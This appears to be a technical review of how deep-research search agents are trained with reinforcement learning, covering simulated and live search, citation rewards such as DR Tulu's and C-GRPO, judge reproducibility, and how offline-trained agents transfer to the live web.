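
ZeroSearch's published examples show how this could happen. The 14B simulator is most reliable about the fact in its prompt. For a query about second place in the 2018 Tour de France, it correctly named Tom Dumoulin, the answer given in the prompt, but the same result put Geraint Thomas, the winner, in third place.

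Another query was for the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*. The simulator correctly named *The Angel of Darkness*, which came out in 1997, but one result gave its year as 1994 and another gave 2018.

Suppose four rollouts each make one claim about the publication year and cite one of these results. If the trainer used DR Tulu's citation reward and GRPO, the scores would be:

| Year in the report | Year in the cited result | Citation reward | Advantage |
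|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1994 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| 1994 | 1994 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| 2018 | 2018 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| 1997 | 1994 | 0.40 | −1.73 |

The claim that gives 1997 is the only true one, and it is also the only one that gets a negative advantage. The penalty is fair as a check on the citation, because the cited text doesn't support 1997. But the policy also gets the full score of 1.00 for each of two incompatible years. A report that cited both results and noted the disagreement could also score 1.00, but no higher than a report that picked one.

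The reward can therefore teach the policy to agree with the text it receives, but not to judge the source of that text:

- **Whether the source exists.** Every identifier from the simulator resolves, because the evidence store holds the invented text. A reader would find nothing behind it.
- **Whether the source is reliable.** ZeroSearch's results have no publisher, author or web address, so the agent can't practise choosing between a government page and an anonymous post.
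- **Whether the source is current.** The results have no reliable dates, so the agent can't learn to prefer a recent figure to an old one.

Sun and colleagues exclude the simulator's words from the update, so the policy isn't directly trained to reproduce invented text. DR Tulu does the same with text from its tools. However, the policy still learns from its own words, including any false claim it repeats from a search result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* warns that imitating a real search engine can introduce plausible false facts that the agent later treats as true.

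The problem is even clearer if the policy writes its own search results. *SSRL* (2025) trains a model to search its own knowledge and reports that this skill carries over to real search. If such a model were trained with a citation reward, it could write a claim, then write the evidence for it, and earn the full reward without learning anything about sources.

Real pages contain mistakes too, but a reader can open a real page, see who published it and compare it with others. An agent that trains on real pages at least encounters these clues about reliability, even if the reward doesn't require it to use them.

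An agent that learns to claim no more than the text supports should make fewer citation errors on any source, real or invented. But it might also learn to trust whatever it reads, and finding out requires testing it with unreliable sources.

### Exact scoring in a closed world

The best way to address this objection is to train in a closed world where the facts are consistent and every document has a permanent identifier. The documents are still fictional, but the developer knows which facts each one contains, so a program can score citations by looking up the facts instead of relying on a judge's opinion.

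Suppose a constructed world contains a tram line, and a report makes three claims about it:

| Claim | Cited pages | Pages that contain the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The line opened in 1998. | Tram line, city history | Tram line |
| Northline runs it. | City history | Tram line |
| Its engineer was born in Velm. | Engineer | Engineer |

Two of the four citations point to a page with the relevant fact, so citation precision is 50 percent. Two of the three claims have a supporting citation, so citation recall is 67 percent. The program detects that the second citation on the first claim is useless, which DR Tulu's formula would miss. It also detects that the second claim is true but cites the wrong page.

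A developer can know exactly what each page states if a program writes the pages. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), a program fills in templates to create articles about fictional people and their families and friends, then generates questions that follow as many as seven relationships. *PhantomEnvironments* uses the program's records to check answers, but the same records could also be used to check citations.

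SearchGym's pages are closer to real prose but harder to score. When DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a page from a list of facts, it may leave one out or add a detail that isn't on the list. The 15 test queries check only whether a search finds the page, so they don't confirm that its text states the fact. A developer who wanted exact citation scores would first need to check every page against its list of facts.

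Reports written in ordinary prose cause a similar problem. A program can look up "tram line, opening year, 1998", but the agent's sentences first have to be converted into that form. The developer could require the agent to record each claim in a fixed format next to the sentence. Otherwise, a language model has to do the conversion, and its mistakes bring back some of the uncertainty that the closed world was meant to remove.

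A closed world could also teach an agent to judge sources, but only if the developer includes sources that differ in quality. For example, the world could include two pages about the tram line's ridership, one from 2019 and one from 2024, plus a blog post with a wrong figure. Since the developer knows the true value for each year, the program could reward the agent for citing the right page. SearchGym's rules are designed to keep every page consistent, which works against this.

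The signs of a good source would also have to resemble those on the real web. If every unreliable page in the constructed world is a blog, the agent may learn to avoid blogs without learning to check dates, authors or evidence. On the real web, it could then reject a good blog post and trust an outdated government page. An agent with this flaw could still get perfect citation scores in the constructed world, so the developer would need to test it on real sources.

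## Keeping the evidence and the judge fixed when citations are scored

Frozen search results remove a large source of variation. When Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice in quick succession, the two lists of ten results had 7.67 in common on average. After a week, the overlap was 6.01.

Even with frozen results, the reward for a finished report can change if any step in the scoring changes. Software extracts text from the saved page, another step splits the report into claims, and the judge compares each claim with some version of the evidence.

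How the trainer splits a report into claims can change the reward even when the report, sources and judge stay the same. In the tram report that earned 0.80, one claim, about the budget and the passengers, was only partly supported. If the trainer splits it into two claims, one gets an F1 of 1 and the other gets 0. The mean F1 then falls from 0.667 to 0.60, and the reward falls from 0.80 to 0.76.

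### The rollout record

To score a report again later, a developer needs a record of what the agent read and how the judge reached its verdicts. For one citation in the tram report, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Reason to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Text shown to the agent | The snippet, exactly as the tool returned it | Shows what the agent could have known |
| Source and identifier | The operator's annual report, text 7 | Links the citation to one text |
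| Capture time | 1 September, 14:06 | Dates the evidence |
| Content hashes | One for the raw page, one for the text shown | Reveals any later change |
| Extractor | Version 2.3, cut at 10,000 characters | Reproduces the text from the raw page |
| Claims | Each claim with the identifiers it cites | Prevents a different split |
| Judge | Exact model version | Providers update and withdraw models |
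| Judge prompt | Full wording | Defines "partial support" |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, fixed random seed | Limits random differences |
| Verdicts | Each verdict with the judge's explanation | Survives if the judge doesn't |

The raw page belongs in the record too, along with the question, the report and any criteria in use at that training step.

The wording of the judge's prompt can reverse a verdict. When the saved text of a source is only its title, one of Shao and colleagues' prompts for checking claims against web pages tells the judge to accept the citation if the title suggests that the paper is relevant. *InsightRAG* (2026), which tests systems that write scientific surveys, uses a prompt that forbids the judge to infer support from a title.

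Prompts also differ in how they treat missing text. With Shao and colleagues' prompt, the judge returns no verdicts if the page is empty or contains an error message, which presumably removes those claims from the count. *InsightRAG* marks a reference as unsupported if it can't be verified. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, has a separate label for insufficient material, and its instructions to the judge state that a failed download doesn't contradict a claim. Suppose a report has 20 citations, of which 15 are supported, two are unsupported and three have no text. Its share of supported citations is 88 percent if the three without text are left out and 75 percent if they count as failures.

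Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1. If those rates applied to a report with 36 cited claims, scoring it again would change up to about two verdicts at temperature 0 and 11 at temperature 1.

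A judge's consistency also depends on the task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of cases on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. The judges were more consistent when they assessed summaries, a task closer to checking a citation.

### Snippets, full pages and summaries

The judge can check a claim against the snippet the agent saw, the full saved page, or a model-written summary of the page. Suppose the tram report now cites the operator's annual report for its claim about ridership. The snippet says only that ridership fell in 2020. Several paragraphs into the page, the operator gives the decline as 20 percent. The summary wrongly gives the decline as a third.

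The table shows the reward for the whole four-claim report under DR Tulu's formula, with a true and a false version of the claim.

| Claim in the report | Snippet | Full page | Mistaken summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridership fell by a fifth in 2020. (true) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Ridership fell by a third in 2020. (false) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The snippet partly supports both versions, so scoring against it does not favor the true one. With the summary, the false version gets the higher reward, and only with the full page does the true version score higher.

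Full pages have drawbacks too. An agent that read only the snippet and guessed "a fifth" would also earn 0.95, so the policy could learn to add figures from memory without checking that the page contains them. The judge also has to read a lot of text. If a report cites 36 different pages of 10,000 characters each, that is about 90,000 tokens. At the 256 rollouts per step used to train DR Tulu, the total would be about 23 million tokens per update.

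DR Tulu's judge may read a snippet or a page extract, depending on what the agent cited. *CompareDR* gives its judge passages from the source and leaves out search snippets. *InsightRAG* gives its judge the full paper with page numbers and asks it to identify the strongest passage, so a person can check the verdict quickly.

During training, the best default is probably to score citations against the text the agent saw, because the policy should learn to claim only what it has read. A developer can also score a sample of reports against the full pages. Claims that pass only with the full page are probably guesses or facts from memory. Claims that pass only with the shorter text may be missing a qualification or repeating a mistake in a summary.

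### Agents that read a digest

Some agents never see the page itself. *Iris* (2026) describes two search agents trained with live search. A large Qwen model compresses each page into a short digest based on the agent's query, and the agent reads only the digest. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tool. The agent submits a web address and a question, and a small Gemini model reads the page and returns a brief answer or a message that the page doesn't contain one.

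Digests save space, which is limited because Wan and colleagues' agent can hold only about 32,000 tokens, and a few long pages could fill that. Both systems reward correct answers but not citations, so a bad digest matters only if it leads to a wrong answer, though it would matter more if citations were rewarded.

An agent that reads digests of web pages cites the page but writes its claim from the digest. The citation is accurate only if the digest supports the claim and the page supports the digest. If each condition holds for 95 percent of citations and the errors are independent, both hold for about 90 percent. Training the policy can improve only how well its claims follow the digest.

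Digests vary with the query, like the question-specific summaries in Peng and colleagues' cache, so the record needs more than a hash of the page. It needs the digest itself, the query that produced it, and the summarizer's version, prompt and settings.

In *Iris*, the model that writes the digests also judges the answers. It runs inside the training cluster, so no outside provider can change or withdraw it during a run. But if it judged citations too, it would be comparing the report with digests it had written, and it might accept its own misreadings.

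A developer could have the summarizer copy passages word for word instead of paraphrasing. A program could then confirm that each passage appears in the saved page, and the judge could read the passages. The summarizer might still leave out a sentence that qualifies the claim, so the full-page check would still be useful.

### The C-GRPO reward

*Chaining the Evidence* rewards an agent for supporting each step that leads to its answer. Its method, citation-aware group relative policy optimization (C-GRPO), starts by splitting each training question into single facts. Take an invented question: which engineer, born in a port town, designed a tram line that opened in 1998? It gives four criteria:

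- The line opened in 1998.
- The engineer designed the line.
- The engineer was born in the town.
- The town is a port.

The judge first checks whether the final response names the engineer, the line and the town. If it doesn't name the town, the last two criteria fail.

The trainer then extracts up to 20 cited web addresses from the response and gathers all the evidence the agent saw from those pages: search snippets, the first 10,000 characters of any page it opened, and passages it found by keyword. The trainer removes duplicates and gives the judge the whole collection. The judge decides whether the collection fully supports each criterion, with no credit for partial support.

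Finally, the supported criteria must connect to the answer. Suppose the evidence supports everything except the claim that the engineer designed the line. The opening date is then correct but no longer linked to the engineer, so it doesn't count. That leaves two of the four criteria, so the rubric reward is 0.5. This step stops the policy from getting credit for facts about an unrelated line.

The total reward for a correct answer is:

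reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (rubric reward ÷ highest rubric reward in the group)

A wrong answer gets 0, however good its evidence. When the researchers instead gave the rubric reward to every rollout, the four-billion-parameter agent's score on GAIA dropped from 50.2 to 40.8 percent, below the 46.0 percent it had before reinforcement learning. Its scores on the other three benchmarks also ended up lower than before reinforcement learning.

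The researchers attribute this to groups with few correct answers. Suppose five of eight rollouts exceed the length limit and get 0, while the other three give wrong answers with equally good evidence. If those three receive any rubric reward, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1.29, and the policy learns to produce well-cited wrong answers. Under C-GRPO, all eight get 0 and the group has no effect on the policy.

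C-GRPO did improve the evidence behind correct answers. On a set of BrowseComp questions that every agent solved, the 30-billion-parameter agent had cited support for 6.2 of about 10 criteria before reinforcement learning. Training with C-GRPO raised this to 6.6, while training with answer rewards alone lowered it to 5.3. However, the test favours C-GRPO because it uses the same kind of criteria that C-GRPO trains on.

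C-GRPO also doesn't check where citations are placed. The judge is given the evidence from all cited pages together, so a response can attach every link to the wrong sentence and still get full marks. For long reports, a developer would also need to check each claim against its own citations, as in DR Tulu.

The same response can score differently in different groups because the formula divides by the group's highest rubric reward. A correct answer with a rubric reward of 0.5 gets 1.00 if 0.5 is the best in its group and 0.85 if another rollout has a perfect 1. A developer has to save the whole group to reproduce the reward.

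### Fixed and changing criteria

The criteria in C-GRPO and DEEPRUBRIC stay the same throughout training, while DR Tulu adds new ones at every step. Before training, a model writes some permanent criteria for each question after a web search. During training, GPT-4.1 proposes new criteria based on both the searches and the reports. The trainer drops any that give every rollout the same score and keeps up to five whose scores vary most across rollouts.

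Shao and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every way a policy will go wrong. In a small test, they trained a model on a single request for a survey paper. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code, which became less common after the changing criteria began to penalize it. In the comparison run, the only criterion was that the survey should mention a particular paper, so almost any added criterion would have helped. In larger tests on three benchmarks, removing the changing criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap grew during training.

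Changing criteria can also keep distinguishing between reports after every rollout meets the original ones.

The drawback is that scores from different steps aren't comparable. Suppose a report meets three of the five changing criteria at step 100. By step 1,000, the trainer has dropped two of those three because every rollout now meets them, and has added two that the report fails. The report's score on these criteria falls from 0.6 to 0.2 even though its text hasn't changed. The reward curve could therefore stay flat while the agent improves.

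Fixed criteria avoid this, and a developer can check them for mistakes before training starts. They suit C-GRPO because its questions are built from separate facts. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not work for open-ended questions, where some requirements are unstated. A developer who prefers criteria that change during training can save the full list at every step and regularly score the policy on separate questions with fixed criteria.

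The weight of the citation reward can also change during training. Shao and colleagues turned the reward off after step 650 because it had levelled off and was slowing training. They turned it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The reward was active for about a third of the run.

A shorter experiment had suggested that removing the citation reward was safe. From step 650 to step 1,300, the agent's average benchmark score was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. The later drop suggests that an agent can keep its citation habits for a while after the reward stops, so a short test may miss the damage.

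### A repeat-scoring check

With complete records, a developer can measure how much each part of the scoring affects the reward. The developer first scores the same saved reports several times with nothing changed, then replaces the judge, the extractor and the evidence one at a time, restoring each original before replacing the next part. Unlike the replay test, this requires no new web requests.

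The table gives invented numbers for four reports on one question. "Average change" is the average absolute difference from the original rewards.

| What changes | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D | Average change | Advantages that change sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scoring | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | | |
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Judge | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.060 | 0 |
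| Extractor | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.038 | 2 |
| Snippets replaced by full pages | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.030 | 1 |

The new judge changes rewards the most on average but would hardly affect training, because it is stricter with every report and GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The new extractor changes only report A's reward, perhaps because it cuts off a supporting sentence. That lowers A's advantage from +1.18 to −0.61 and makes C's positive, although C's reward is the same. A developer who looked only at the average change would worry about the judge, even though the extractor would affect training more.

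A real check needs many more reports. Fifty questions with eight rollouts each give 400 reports, and scoring each report five times under each of the four conditions takes 8,000 scorings. The developer can then report the effect of each replacement alongside the standard deviation across the five repeats. An effect no larger than that standard deviation may be noise.

Benchmark averages are a poor substitute for this check. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the same rollouts twice, the average moved only from 37.67 to 37.51 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and from 66.18 to 66.43 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Individual scores, which GRPO uses to train the model, could have changed much more if increases and decreases cancelled out in the average.

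Agreement on short answers is also a poor guide to how well judges check citations. Wan and colleagues found that a cheap judge and a stronger one agreed on 97.62 percent of verdicts, but both had a reference answer to compare with. The judge in *Chaining the Evidence* was 97.7 percent accurate at recognizing what a response had named and 95.1 percent accurate on criteria that needed cited support. This small difference fits the idea that checking support is harder.

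A judge that gives consistent scores can still be wrong. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.886 to 0.969 between repeated calls to the same model, but only 0.56 to 0.75 between the model and human raters. Averaging more scores from such a judge would make its mistakes more consistent.

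People therefore need to read some of the claims themselves, starting with those where a replacement changed the verdict. They should also read a random sample of the others, because two judges can make the same mistake.

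## How agents trained offline perform with live search

Users will run an agent on the live web even if it was trained on frozen data. Most tests of how well agents handle the switch use questions with short answers, so they measure whether an agent still finds the right answer but not whether it cites the right source.

### The case for live training

*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that research agents need to train on the real web. Training with a fixed corpus assumes the corpus contains everything the agent needs. On the web, information may be missing or out of date, search results vary in quality, and sites lay out their pages differently.

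The agent sends queries to a live search engine and gets ten results, each with a title, link and snippet. To read a page, it calls a separate reading agent, which goes through the page in segments and notes anything relevant. The reading agent skips the rest of the page if the opening segments are mostly irrelevant. Training uses GRPO, with a reward for word overlap with the correct answer and a penalty of −1 for output in the wrong format.

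The trained agent beat prompt-only agents by up to 28.9 points and agents trained by reinforcement learning with local retrieval by up to 7.2 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that live training is "a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents.

The 7.2-point gain is weak evidence for that conclusion because it is the largest in the comparison, not the average. The agents also used different tools. DeepResearcher's reading agent works through whole web pages, while the local systems return short, prepared passages. Better reading could have raised the score even if live training taught the policy nothing extra.

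The live training also used some frozen data, because the researchers reused the results of identical queries for a set period, such as seven days. A batch of rollouts can send thousands of searches and page reads at once, so they also spread the requests over 50 servers and retried those that failed.

A developer can improve the coverage of a frozen corpus. When Zhao and colleagues added missing documents to their Wikipedia corpus, all four of their training methods did better. But more documents would not give an agent practice with cluttered pages or failed requests.

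Other comparisons show smaller or mixed benefits from live search. *Search-E1* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same data and settings, once with Wikipedia and once with Google. With GRPO alone, the agent answered 36.7 percent of multi-step questions with Wikipedia and 37.2 percent with Google. Adding self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, raised the scores to 38.2 and 38.9 percent. These results suggest that live search adds little for questions like these, but they don't measure transfer because each agent used the same search source in training and testing.

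The two versions of ASearcher that Zhang and colleagues tested also gave a mixed result, since each led on one of two benchmarks.

### The same training with local and live search

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, trained two copies of an agent that answers questions about images. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images and text. During training, one copy searched a 2025 Wikipedia dump and the other searched Google. Both trained for one epoch, a single pass through the training questions, with identical settings. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, tested with live text search.

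| | Trained with local Wikipedia | Trained with live Google |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 48.83% | 50.71% |
| Time spent on tool calls | 457.3 seconds | 6,017.8 seconds |
| Price of text searches | Almost nothing | $0.50 per 1,000 |

The live-trained agent scored 1.88 points higher than the locally trained one. Yan and colleagues note that local training kept over 96 percent of the live-trained agent's accuracy, but that figure includes what the model could do before training. With the same tools, the untrained model averaged 26.0 percent. Local training added 22.8 points and live training added 24.7, so local training produced about 92 percent of the gain from live training. In the earlier comparison by Peng and colleagues, training with saved responses produced 81 percent of the gain.

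The paper describes local training as 13.1 times faster, but that ratio compares only the time spent on tool calls. Training also includes generating rollouts and updating the model's weights. If the tool-call figures measure elapsed time and the rest of training took ten hours, local search would have cut the total from 11.7 to 10.1 hours, making training about 1.15 times as fast.

The savings on search fees were small too. One epoch covers 6,549 questions with eight rollouts each, or 52,392 rollouts. Even if every rollout made the maximum of nine tool calls, all text searches, live search would have cost about $236.

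Each version was run only once, so the 1.88-point lead could partly be chance. One of the five benchmarks, MMSearch, has only 171 questions but counts for a fifth of the average. Sixteen more correct answers there would account for the whole lead.

The gap might also change with longer training. The finished agent, trained locally for two epochs, averaged 52.8 percent in the paper's tests of different rewards, about 4 points more than after one epoch. A second epoch would probably have helped the live version too, but the comparison covers only one epoch of training.

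Both versions, including the local one, used saved results from Google's image search, which contained the titles of real web pages. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of replacing live text search.

Many of the training questions came from news sites such as CNN and the BBC, and a Wikipedia dump can't answer all of them. Yan and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent for correctly deciding whether to search, even if the search found nothing. They first had the untrained model attempt each question eight times without tools. They counted searching as the correct decision if all eight attempts failed, and answering directly as correct otherwise. The reward for this decision made up 20 percent of the total.

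A locally trained agent without this reward averaged 52.6 percent with live search, only 0.2 points less than the agent trained with it. This result gives little support to the researchers' claim that the reward makes local training carry over to the web. The agent trained without the reward used a tool for nearly every question, so the reward's main benefit was to avoid unnecessary searches.

### Agents trained on Wikipedia and tested on harder questions

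*SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained agents only on the 2018 Wikipedia dump, then had them use Google to answer much harder questions. A language model wrote the training questions from Wikipedia pages, and each was meant to take three to seven searches. A search agent then tried to answer them. If it never reached the expected answer or needed too few searches, the language model used a record of the attempts to revise the question.

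Xu and colleagues used 20,000 of these questions to train two sizes of Qwen2.5. They compared these models with versions trained on 20,000 MuSiQue questions, or on about 150,000 generally simpler ones from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In the live tests, the agents received Google's top three snippets for each query. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column covers search-dependent questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions.

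| Model | Training questions | GAIA | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 12.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 3B | MuSiQue | 13.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3B | SAGE | 18.8 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 7B | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 14.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 7B | MuSiQue | 15.6 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| 7B | SAGE | 24.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

On GAIA, using Google search, the 7B model trained on SAGE questions beat the one trained on MuSiQue by 8.4 points, or about nine of 103 questions. Its lead on the researchers' own Wikipedia questions was 8.5 points, so the advantage of better training questions was almost the same with Google. In *CuSearch*, by contrast, more than half of the gain from a better training method was lost when the agent switched from simulated to real search.

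Training on SAGE questions gave little or no advantage on the other two benchmarks. On BrowseComp, the 3B models all scored 1.0 percent, or about two of the 200 questions. The 7B model trained on SAGE led by half a point, or one question. On Humanity's Last Exam, the 7B model trained on MuSiQue scored one point higher.

Xu and colleagues suggest that BrowseComp is too hard for the 3B model and that the specialized science in Humanity's Last Exam is too different from the training questions. The scores are too low to tell whether the agents failed to adapt to Google or couldn't have answered the questions with any search tool. The table also includes no agent trained with live search, so it can't show how much accuracy agents lose by training on Wikipedia instead.

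Li, Qu and colleagues trained an agent on local web pages, and it scored 71.3 percent on GAIA, so offline training doesn't always lead to low scores on that benchmark. They argue that a training corpus should resemble the web's structure but leave out its random failures.

### Learning from stored rollouts

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B on 33,000 rollouts from stronger models, which had researched questions on the live web. The 33,000 exclude rollouts with tool errors, wrong answers or other problems.

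The next step was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples. The fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and a judge scored the attempts. The researchers paired the two best with the two worst and kept about 21,000 pairs in which the better rollout had a strictly higher score. For each pair, the trainer minimizes:

loss = −log σ(β × (Δ better − Δ worse))

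Here Δ is the log probability of a rollout under the current model minus its log probability under a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse rollout to the better one. The trainer needs only the saved text, so it runs no searches.

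The table compares the resulting agent with WebExplorer-8B, which was trained with live reinforcement learning. All the tests used live search, and the scores are percentages of correct answers. WebWalkerQA tests how well agents find information within websites.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after fine-tuning | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
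| BrowseComp in Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer-8B each scored higher on three benchmarks, and their averages are almost equal, at 35.9 and 36.2 percent. They also trained on different questions, so the table compares their complete training methods, not just offline and live learning.

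OffSeeker's stored rollouts contain real search results and web pages, so the experiment shows that an agent can become competitive without searching during training. It does not show that a fixed corpus can replace the web as a source of experience.

Zhou and colleagues list the search cost of training OffSeeker as zero, which leaves out the cost of collecting the rollouts. Their questions took an average of 11.2 tool calls each. At their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, 33,000 rollouts would cost about $370 if every call were a search, not counting discarded attempts or those made for DPO. They spent about $350 on searches for a 50-step trial of live GRPO. Other developers can reuse stored rollouts without paying again. Training on stored rollouts also avoids the delay of live search, since each step of the trial took 20 to 30 minutes.

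### Developing offline and training live

A developer can also use an offline environment to choose the training method and then train the final agent on the live web. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSailor-V2*, did this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

1. They built an offline copy of Wikipedia with simulated web tools.
2. They generated training and test questions that this copy could answer.
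3. They used it to try out training settings and reward designs quickly and cheaply.
4. They ran the final training with real tools and the settings that had worked offline.

This procedure applies the settings from offline training to the live web, but not necessarily the trained weights. *ProMMSearchAgent* relies more on offline training, because the policy itself has to work with a search engine it has never used.

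Li, Zhang and colleagues report that rewards and accuracy followed similar trends offline and on the live web, and that changes that stabilized training offline also stabilized it on the web. Their main evidence is the reward curve from the final training, which rises fairly steadily. The curve shows that the chosen settings worked, but showing how much the offline stage helped would require a run with settings tuned only on the live web.

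A final stage of live reinforcement learning raised WebSailor-V2's score from 24.4 to 35.3 percent on BrowseComp and from 28.3 to 44.1 percent on the Chinese version. DPO on stored rollouts improved OffSeeker by only 2.2 and 2.4 points on the same benchmarks. This comparison is the best evidence here that live reinforcement learning can add something that stored rollouts don't, although WebSailor-V2 is larger than OffSeeker and was trained on different data.

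On easier benchmarks, reinforcement learning mostly made the agent more consistent. On GAIA, its single-attempt accuracy rose by 8.1 points. The share of questions it solved at least once in three attempts rose by only 2.9 points, so the agent could already solve most of these questions some of the time.

The live stage also shielded the agent from some of the web's problems. A management layer limited the request rate, cached results, retried requests that timed out and switched to backup sources. Li, Zhang and colleagues wanted the tools to seem stable and predictable to the agent.

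The researchers also trained an agent directly on BrowseComp's more realistic test questions, but it performed much worse than one trained on their generated questions. They suspect that the human-written questions were too few and too inconsistent to learn from.

The changing web may still help by keeping the policy's choices varied. They stayed varied throughout the live training, and the researchers suspect that the shifting search results were the reason. Measuring how varied the choices stay during offline training would test this idea.

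### Skills that should carry over

How to split a question into parts depends on the question, not on the search engine, so an agent should be able to learn this skill from any corpus that holds the answers. The GAIA results in *SAGE* are consistent with this. The models trained on SAGE and MuSiQue used the same corpus, algorithm and number of questions, so the difference in their scores probably comes from the questions themselves. But splitting may not be the only skill involved. In samples of 100 solved questions, 35 percent of the SAGE questions required calculation and 32 percent required reasoning about time, compared with 5 and 8 percent for MuSiQue.

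The ability to rephrase queries should also transfer, at least in part. Yan and colleagues found that their agent moved from vague queries, such as asking who is in an image, to specific names. They also tested 246 questions for which the agent had searched for text, keeping its queries the same but changing the search engine. The agent answered 64.1 percent correctly with Google's results and 56.1 percent with the local engine's.

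They consider this proof that the agent learned to search in a way that works with any engine. The test does show that an agent trained to search Wikipedia can write queries that find useful results on Google. But an agent trained with Google might have written better ones, and the score may be higher with Google only because the web contains more of the answers.

Whether a query technique works can depend on the search engine. In a BrowseComp example from *WebSailor-V2*, the agent had to identify a company from clues about its finances, a lawsuit and a change of leadership. After broad queries failed, the agent searched for short phrases in quotation marks, including "will become" and "third quarter", and found FormFactor, a chip-testing company. An agent trained only with embedding retrieval, which doesn't look for exact phrases, would have little reason to learn this technique.

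In *ProMMSearchAgent*, the decision to start a search carried over well from local training to live search. Before training, the model used a tool for 80.5 percent of the questions in SimpleVQA, an easier benchmark, and 71.4 percent of those in LiveVQA, which is based on recent news. After training, it used a tool for 74.7 percent of SimpleVQA questions and 94.0 percent of LiveVQA questions. Its tool use with live search thus better matched how much each benchmark required it.

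There is less evidence about when agents stop searching. If the training corpus always contains the answer, an agent may learn to stop at the first plausible page. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which their live-trained agent found the correct answer with its first tool call but kept checking. They also report that it admits when it can't find an answer. Both observations come from individual cases, and there is no count for a locally trained agent. The reward doesn't directly encourage an agent to admit that it found no answer, since a refusal normally shares no words with the correct answer and scores zero, just like a wrong guess.

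### Skills tied to the environment

Reading cluttered pages is the most obvious skill an agent can't learn from clean passages, but these studies barely test it, because in most of them the policy never reads a full web page during the live tests.

| Study | Text the policy receives in live tests |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Snippets and notes from a reading agent |
| Xu and colleagues | Three snippets per query |
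| Zhou and colleagues | Search results and page summaries by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Search results and page summaries by a Qwen3 model |

OffSeeker, an offline-trained agent with 8 billion parameters, uses a 671-billion-parameter model to summarize web pages for it. Its good results on the live web suggest that a developer can have another model find the relevant sentences among menus and advertisements, but they don't show that an offline-trained policy can do this itself. With this setup, the agent may also cite a page incorrectly because the summary was wrong.

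How well these agents recover from errors is also untested. Zhou and colleagues removed rollouts with tool errors from their fine-tuning data, and both live-trained agents had automatic retries. An agent trained on the live web may therefore see few failures, while a developer can add as many as needed to an offline environment. To find out which kind of training prepares an agent better, researchers could make the same share of requests fail in a live test of agents trained each way and compare how much their accuracy drops.

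Wikipedia gives an agent little practice at judging sources because its articles vary little in quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues added plausible but false details to their training material, such as the publication year of a related paper by the same author. This lets the agent practice spotting contradictions offline. But a short-answer reward penalizes the use of a poor source only if it leads to a wrong answer.

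An agent trained on an old corpus also gets little practice with dates, because the corpus usually holds only one version of each page. ProMMSearchAgent still scored 32.5 percent on LiveVQA's news questions, compared with 28.3 percent for MMSearch-R1, an agent trained with live search. The two agents used different training questions and rewards, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about the effect of the search environment.

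The one-epoch comparison could answer the question more directly, but it gives only an average over five benchmarks. If the live version's whole 1.88-point lead came from LiveVQA, that version would be 9.4 points ahead on recent news and level on the other four benchmarks. Separate scores for questions about events before and after the Wikipedia dump would show whether the lead is much larger for later events.
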